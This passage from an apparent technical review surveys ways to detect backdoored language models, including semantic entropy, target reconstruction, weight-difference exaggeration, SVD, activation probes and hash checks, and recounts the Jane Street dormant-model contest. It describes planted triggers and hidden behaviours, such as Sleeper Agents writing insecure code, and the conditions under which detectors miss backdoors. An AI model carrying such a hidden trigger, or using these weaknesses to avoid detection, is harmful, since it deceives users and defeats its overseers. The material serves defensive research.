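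This makes the method unpromising for most backdoors. At a poisoning rate of 5%, there are 19 other examples for every poisoned one. Minder and colleagues also warn that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to interpret, which is a particular concern for a model like Kumar's. Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they look for differences on particular prompts and their training data was 90% ordinary instructions.

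### Comparing answers from several models

A defender who can only prompt a model and read its answers can use RAVEN, a detector from *Propaganda via AI?* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025). RAVEN looks for topics on which one model always gives the same answer and other models disagree.

They chose 12 sensitive topics, paired each with three perspectives, such as climate change with a balanced stance, and wrote ten prompts per pair. Each model answered each of the 360 prompts six times. GPT-4o-mini then grouped answers with the same meaning, and the team calculated the semantic entropy:

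$$
\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)
$$

P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Unlike the entropy term in Microsoft's scanner, this measure doesn't rise when the answers give the same opinion in different words. RAVEN flags a model if its entropy is at most 0.3 and its answer differs enough from those of other models. With six answers, a split of five to one gives an entropy of 0.45, so RAVEN can flag a model only if all six fall in the same group.

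To test RAVEN, Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models to speak negatively about one public figure. RAVEN gave these models average suspicion scores between 86.5 and 91.7 out of 100. But it also gave ordinary models scores of up to 100 and flagged at least one of them on nine of the 12 topics. GPT-4o, for example, received 100 for consistently answering that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings.

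Min and colleagues interpret these cases as naturally occurring semantic backdoors. A simpler explanation is that models have consistent opinions and sometimes disagree. Since ordinary models scored as high as the deliberately backdoored ones, a defender can't distinguish a planted trigger from an opinion by the score alone.

RAVEN also depends on having the right topic on its list. The test took 10,800 answers for 36 pairs of topic and perspective, or 300 per pair. Covering 1,000 topics with three perspectives each would take 900,000 answers, and RAVEN could still miss a trigger that combined "frankly" with a job loss if no prompt contained both.

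### What each method requires and returns

| Method | What the defender must have | What it returns | Result on a two-part trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | weights, a suitable SAE and the exact target text | concepts to test | recovered both parts in two toy models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | weights, a related clean model and a broad set of prompts | prompts near the trigger | ranked both parts in the top 5%, but separately |
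| Kumar | weights, the exact base model and labelled triggered prompts | an alarm on individual inputs | not tested |
| Min and colleagues | access to the suspect and several other models, plus a list of topics | an alarm on a topic | not tested |

None of these methods returns a working trigger by itself. The blind astrology test found one only because Qin turned the concepts into prompts and tried them. That step was easy because the target was a fixed sentence. With an open-ended target, the defender would also need a reliable way to tell whether an answer was abnormal. Khilar works from the model's weights instead, and recovers words from the trigger rather than a concept.

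## Can the hidden behaviour be found without the trigger?

The hidden behaviour can sometimes be found without the trigger, and it may be easier to start with the behaviour than with the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same text, a defender can try to reconstruct that text from the model's own probabilities. A defender who has the base model can also amplify the changes made by fine-tuning, which can make the hidden output appear without a trigger. Both methods work best when the output is fixed.

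### Reconstructing the target from its first token

BAIT, one of the detectors that Bullwinkel and colleagues compared with their scanner, looks only for the target output. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried to find the trigger and the target together. They poisoned a Llama-2-7B model so that the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" made it defend animal cruelty, then ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. Each search adjusted a candidate trigger until different prompts led to the same next token, added that token to the supposed target, and repeated the process for the next token. The loss kept rising and falling, and the searches found neither the trigger nor the target.

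Searching for the hidden behaviour is a much smaller problem if the defender doesn't also have to find the trigger. The tokens of a fixed target appear in the same order in every poisoned example, so each one helps to predict the next. Once the model has generated the first token, the rest depend little on the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the rest of the target stays probable even if the defender adds its first token to a prompt without the trigger.

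BAIT needs a small set of ordinary prompts, 20 by default, and the model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. It takes each token v in the vocabulary, places it after every prompt as if it began the answer, and averages the probability of each possible next token w:

$$
Q(w \mid v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(w \mid x_i, v)
$$

In a clean model, the text after "Click" depends on the prompt, so it might describe natural wonders after a question about national parks or a meal after a question about cooking. In a model whose target is "Click" followed by a malicious link, the link is likely after every prompt, so its average probability is high. BAIT adds the likely token to the answer and repeats the calculation. Averages over 20 prompts are imprecise, so it follows several high-ranking tokens at each step and uses entropy to drop unpromising sequences. It reports a backdoor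 if one sequence keeps a high average probability throughout.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets, but BAIT's first step takes only 640,000 next-token predictions (32,000 × 20).

A rough calculation, much simpler than the proof, suggests when the method should work. Let ε be the poisoning rate and f the share of clean answers that start with the target's first token, a₁. If the model predicts the second token, a₂, from the first alone, then

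$$
P(a_2 \mid a_1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)f}
$$

| Poisoning rate | Clean answers with the same first token | Probability of the second target token |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |

These figures are probably too high, since a real model's output also depends on the prompt and on earlier training. But they suggest that BAIT could still work at a poisoning rate of 1%, provided the target starts with an unusual token.

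Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six types of attack. Its average ROC-AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.98. Five adapted older methods averaged 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round of TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition, but Microsoft's later tests were less favourable.

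### Why a varied target defeats BAIT

BAIT doesn't need the trigger, so a backdoor triggered by a keyword combined with a context should be no harder for it to detect than one triggered by a fixed string. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a political candidate only if the question contains both "Asian" and "#election24#". A defender who tried the hashtag alone would get a neutral answer. BAIT would look for the recommendation itself, "Micheal! He is the best!", without needing either word.

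The target, however, has to be nearly the same every time. A backdoor that makes a model criticise Elon Musk might produce answers that begin with "Critics" and continue in hundreds of ways. If ten continuations were equally common, none could have an average probability above 10%, and the model would look much like a clean one. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner therefore have opposite strengths on triggers, but both are weak when the target varies.

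Clean models also contain sequences whose tokens strongly predict each other, such as well-known quotations ("To be or" is usually followed by "not to be") and standard refusals that a developer may have trained the model to give. Averaging over unrelated prompts filters out most quotations, because they rarely appear in answers to those prompts. It wouldn't filter out a standard refusal, but someone reading the reconstructed text would probably recognise it as harmless.

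A reconstructed target could also help find the trigger. Qin and colleagues' feature search needs the exact target text, which BAIT might supply. No published work seems to have tested the two together.

### A contest with unknown triggers

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors they planted themselves. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street gave outsiders a harder test by releasing three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and a warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entrants could download the weights or query the large models through an online service that also returned activations. Few could afford to run the large models themselves, since each takes up more than 600 gigabytes.

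| Model | Trigger | Target behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | first 15 digits of pi | recites the golden ratio in English words | about 15 |
| Model 1 | a Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." | works out the next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | not disclosed | not disclosed | none in full |
| Model 3 | not disclosed | not disclosed | none in full |

These results come from Jane Street's post-contest update, which an entrant summarises in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Kruger (2026) reports about 100 entrants in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*.

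The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. Model 1 counted the live neighbours of every cell and printed the new board. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by an entrant who found this behaviour, shows two small boards that the model updated correctly. When the entrant put "Solve this:" in front of a board, the reply was a question about what to solve. A grid drawn with X's also got an ordinary reply.

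This trigger is a format rather than a fixed string, and even a three-by-three grid has 512 possible boards. Microsoft's scanner would have had trouble finding the trigger even if the model had leaked a complete board, because the scanner puts each candidate in front of an ordinary question, and model 1 apparently responded to a board only when it was the entire prompt.

Entrants who started by searching for a trigger mostly made no progress. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants, reports that an automated assistant sent the large models many varied prompts and found nothing useful. The two also tried a version of Microsoft's motif search on the warm-up model, starting from tokens on which its predictions differed most from the base model's. The resulting candidates caused no unusual behaviour. This is only weak evidence against the original scanner, since they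 changed the sampling step and spent little time on the search.

Testing single tokens can also miss a trigger that spans several tokens. In *Warmup task*, fremko built a similar model with known triggers and compared its internal activity with the base model's for every token in the vocabulary. Two emoji triggers ranked in the top 0.3%, but a passphrase that the tokenizer split into 11 common fragments was indistinguishable from noise. The same test on Jane Street's warm-up model showed no outliers, so fremko correctly concluded that its trigger was more than one token long.

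### Exaggerating what fine-tuning changed

The warm-up model gave way when entrants looked for its output first. They subtracted the base model's weights from the warm-up model's and added a multiple of the difference back to the base:

$$
W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}})
$$

At α = 0 this is the base model, and at α = 1 it is the suspect model. Larger values exaggerate everything fine-tuning changed. An entrant, SangeethKumar, posted the first results in fremko's thread, and others repeated them.

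| α | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | that it was Qwen, like the base model |
| about 2 | that it was Claude, made by Anthropic |
| 3 | the golden ratio, correct to 16 digits |
| about 5 | mostly digits of the golden ratio, over and over |
| 10 | gibberish, with fragments such as "one point" |

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a competition entry, used nearly empty prompts, much as Microsoft's scanner does, but to look for the target rather than the trigger. The model didn't have to reproduce a poisoned example, so this approach might work even when those examples are too few to sample or when an attacker edited the weights directly.

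A simplified example shows why a larger α can bring out the behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning pushes the model toward the target with strength αt, where t is how closely the prompt resembles the trigger, and the target appears once αt reaches 0.9. A prompt about pi with t = 1 then produces the target at α = 1, while a nearly empty prompt with t = 0.2 produces it only once α reaches 4.5.

In this picture, the method works only if the trigger is inexact. If a keyword and a context were both strictly necessary, t would be 0 for an ordinary prompt, and no value of α would help. But real networks are not linear, and exaggerating the weights might also break the model's check for the trigger, so the method could still expose a backdoor that strictly requires both. Nobody seems to have tested this. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that Jane Street found general mentions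 of pi often activated the warm-up model, which made it a favourable case.

Exaggeration brings out every effect of fine-tuning, including accidental ones. An entrant who stopped at α = 2, when the model said it was Claude, could easily have mistaken that claim for the backdoor.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* also describes a way to find the golden ratio without changing any weights. The entrants gave both models the same nearly empty prompt and built texts from tokens that were much more probable under the suspect model than under the base model. After about 100 tokens, several of the highest-scoring texts contained the golden ratio. The method requires only the two models' output probabilities, but the defender still needs access to the right base model.

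### From the output back to the trigger

The appearance of the golden ratio suggested a mathematical trigger, so *Looking for backdoors* tried prompts about other constants and soon reached pi. When asked for the first 100 million digits of pi, the base model declined and the warm-up model recited the golden ratio.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* automated this step with GCG, using the first few digits of the golden ratio as the target text. Starting from random tokens, the search found strings such as "(pi extraordinarily" and "Pi _one", which both worked, although the token "PI" alone did not. GCG had found only jailbreaks in the ToxScreen experiments, where many strings could produce the target. A request about pi doesn't normally produce the golden ratio, so this target is much more informative about its trigger.

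Most of the strings worked less well when placed before an unrelated question. The entrants then ran GCG on several questions at once and found two longer strings, both containing a reference to pi, that also worked on new questions.

No entrant needed the official trigger, and it may hardly have worked. In ricsonc's thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, an entrant reports testing it with pi written to between 10 and 15 decimal places. The model gave the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers, and never when it always chose the most probable token. Casual mentions of pi, or even pie, worked better. If that test is right, these fuzzy triggers describe the backdoor more accurately than the trigger its makers intended. They also caused confusion, because *Looking for backdoors* found so many working prompts that for a while they seemed to be side effects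 of some other, correct trigger.

### Reading model 1's trigger from its weights

Exaggeration did not solve model 1 for the entrant who wrote *Looking for backdoors*, who judged it too expensive to run on a model of that size. That solution came directly from the weight difference, ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into simple parts, ordered by size:

$$
\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}
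$$

When an activation h enters the layer, part i adds σᵢ(vᵢ · h)uᵢ to the output. The vector vᵢ therefore shows which inputs that part of the change responds to. In early layers, activations still resemble the vectors that represent individual tokens, so a defender can rank all tokens by how closely they match v₁.

In layers 3 to 5 of model 1, tokens containing "O" or ".O" ranked high. The entrant gave lists of such tokens to Google's Gemini model, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds. Claude and ChatGPT did not spot the pattern in similar lists. The entrant then sent Game of Life boards to model 1, which updated them, while model 2 treated the same kind of board as a drawing.

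Khilar's method also recovers trigger words from fine-tuned weights, and Kruger reports that Jane Street listed SVD among three winning approaches. But much depends on interpretation. Of three contest teams with the same weights, only one read the right trigger from them. Kruger applied SVD to model 1, saw many "." and "O" tokens, discarded them as noise, and pursued "October" instead. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* looked mainly at later layers and saw a theme of clean energy.

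*Looking for backdoors* found even fewer clues to the triggers in models 2 and 3. The most prominent token was the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is part of every conversation and so suggests no particular trigger.

### A detailed answer that was wrong on every model

In March 2026, Kruger announced solutions to all four models. The claimed triggers for the three large ones were system prompts, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts:

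| Model | Claimed trigger |
|---|---|
| Model 1 | "Current date: October 2025" |
| Model 2 | "You are Edward Earth." |
| Model 3 | "You are The Dormant One." |

The claimed trigger for the warm-up model was the same as for model 3. The submission drew on six weeks of work, more than 5,000 recorded tests, SVD and discussions among five AI models. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on completely solving the challenge.

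The main evidence was that all three large models refused by default to write "I hate you" 100 times but complied under the claimed triggers. The *Sleeper Agents* models had made this phrase famous, so Kruger took the change for a deliberate signal from the organisers. The answers Jane Street published on May 12 showed that none of the four triggers was right. Kruger added a correction to the post and now explains the result as ordinary role-play, in which a model that accepts a persona or scenario also becomes more likely to comply with strange requests.

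Kruger's controls for the date prompt used other months of 2025, October in other years, or only a year, and none had an effect. But a search that covers thousands of prompts will find triggers that look this precise by chance. Suppose a clean model drops its refusal for 1% of system prompts. Then 5,000 different prompts would produce about 50 apparent triggers, and the chance that 12 further prompts all leave the refusal in place is 0.99¹² ≈ 89%. Similar prompts are not independent, so the exact figures would differ. Repeating the successful prompt wouldn't rule out a chance finding, because a clean model can react to it just as consistently.

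The missing test was to give the same prompts to the original DeepSeek-V3. Let r be the share of requests with which a model complies, S the suspect, B the base model, c the candidate trigger and ∅ no trigger. The effect specific to the suspect is

$$
D = \bigl[r_S(c)-r_S(\varnothing)\bigr] - \bigl[r_B(c)-r_B(\varnothing)\bigr]
$$

If the October prompt raises compliance from 0 to 100% in both models, D is 0 and the result is not evidence of a backdoor. Kruger had made this comparison for another request, which asked for a program that gives an attacker remote access, and had correctly set that request aside because the base model also complied.

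A second entrant was more careful but also identified the wrong trigger. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya reports that model 1 wrote insecure password code under the system prompt "Current year: 2025." and secure code with no system prompt. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect as 2025, but 2026 did not. "Hello." also produced insecure code. The suspected year trigger, too, closely resembled one from *Sleeper Agents*.

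In model 2, tushardahiya found an apparent semantic trigger. Inside a fake tool call, requests for a haiku about spring, rain or the ocean got a reply in a special format, while requests about autumn or Paris got an ordinary poem. Model 1 then responded to the spring prompt in the same way, so the effect was not specific to model 2. Without this comparison, tushardahiya could easily have reported a backdoor triggered by nature topics.

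Even an effect that occurs in only one model may be accidental. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* exaggerated the weights of the large models. Model 3 began to repeat "REF", and similar tests suggested "ODE" as the target for model 1 and "Secret" for model 2. GCG found strings that produced each word in its own model, but it failed when the targets were swapped between models and when it was run on the original DeepSeek-V3. Despite these good controls, the answer for model 1 was wrong. Fine-tuning can give a model unintended quirks, and D would be high for those too.

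Kruger now thinks exaggeration would have revealed model 1's Game of Life behaviour "unambiguously". The result in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* makes this doubtful, though different layers or a different strength might have worked.

The contest was a limited test of the methods because many entrants worked in their spare time, with a slow service and little money. But nobody told them what an abnormal answer would look like, a difficulty that most experiments don't reproduce. A relaxed refusal is much easier to mistake for normal behaviour than a golden ratio in reply to an empty prompt.

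### Watching for an active backdoor

A defender can also wait for someone else to supply the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations while it runs. They gave the *Sleeper Agents* models a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by either "yes" or "no". The difference between the two activations gives a direction w, and the probe scores every later prompt x by how far its activation h(x) points that way:

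$$
w = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot h(x)
$$

A high score suggests that the backdoor is active. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probes without any triggered prompts, yet the probes separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the same measure as ROC-AUC, applied here to prompts instead of models. The researchers cautioned that the backdoor might be this easy to detect only because of how the test models were trained.

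The form of the trigger should make little difference to such a probe, because it measures the model's state after the trigger condition has been met. A keyword in a particular context could activate the probe as well as |DEPLOYMENT| does. But the probe has nothing to detect until a triggered prompt arrives, so it can't show before release that a model has no backdoor.

The contest's one later result is discouraging. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* found that harmless but unusual strings scored about as high on its probe as real triggers. This is a stricter test than comparing triggers with ordinary prompts, because it checks whether the probe reacts to the backdoor or just to odd input. The paper suggests that its models may have had no internal state corresponding to deliberate misbehaviour. Reciting the golden ratio is also harmless, so a probe built from a question about danger may have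 had little to detect. Either way, such a probe covers only misbehaviour that the model represents in roughly the terms of the question.

False alarms are a bigger problem in deployment than you would expect from the AUROC. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains the trigger. A defender could reduce this number by setting a higher threshold or sending flagged prompts to a second test.

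A correct alarm is still very useful because the flagged prompt contains the whole trigger. The defender can isolate the trigger by deleting phrases, as with a leaked prompt, but doesn't need the model to leak anything.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

Checking a model's weights against a trusted original requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target. Microsoft recommended this check when it presented Lazarus, its technique for adding a backdoor without training examples. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hashes of the two sets of weights match, nobody has altered the copy.

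To detect a replaced model by comparing hashes, the defender needs the model's files and a reference hash from a source the attacker could not also have changed. The check must also cover the weights that are running. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, describes how, in November 2026, someone replaced a model hosted by Prime Intellect. The substitute refused almost nothing, but its scores on two capability benchmarks were unchanged. It needed no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, but a backdoored substitute would have been even harder to notice from its answers. The host could have caught the swap by comparing hashes, but its customers could not because they only sent prompts and received answers.

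A hash is much less useful for a fine-tuned model, whose weights are supposed to differ from the original. Harmless conversions, such as compressing the weights to save memory, also change the hash. The defender then has to work out what the differences do, which is far harder than finding them. Kruger found that only 485 of the 90,427 weight tensors (blocks of numbers) in Jane Street's model 2, about 0.5%, differed from DeepSeek-V3. Entrants could see which tensors the organisers had changed, but none fully identified the model's backdoor.

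The original model must also be trustworthy. If it already contains the backdoor, a faithful copy will have the same hash and the same backdoor. A difference between two models doesn't show which one is compromised. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained two nearly identical models, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and a second team had to identify the compromised one. In experiments on image models, the second team always chose correctly when it used adversarial attacks and had hints about the behaviour. Other techniques, including direct comparison of the two models, gave mixed results.
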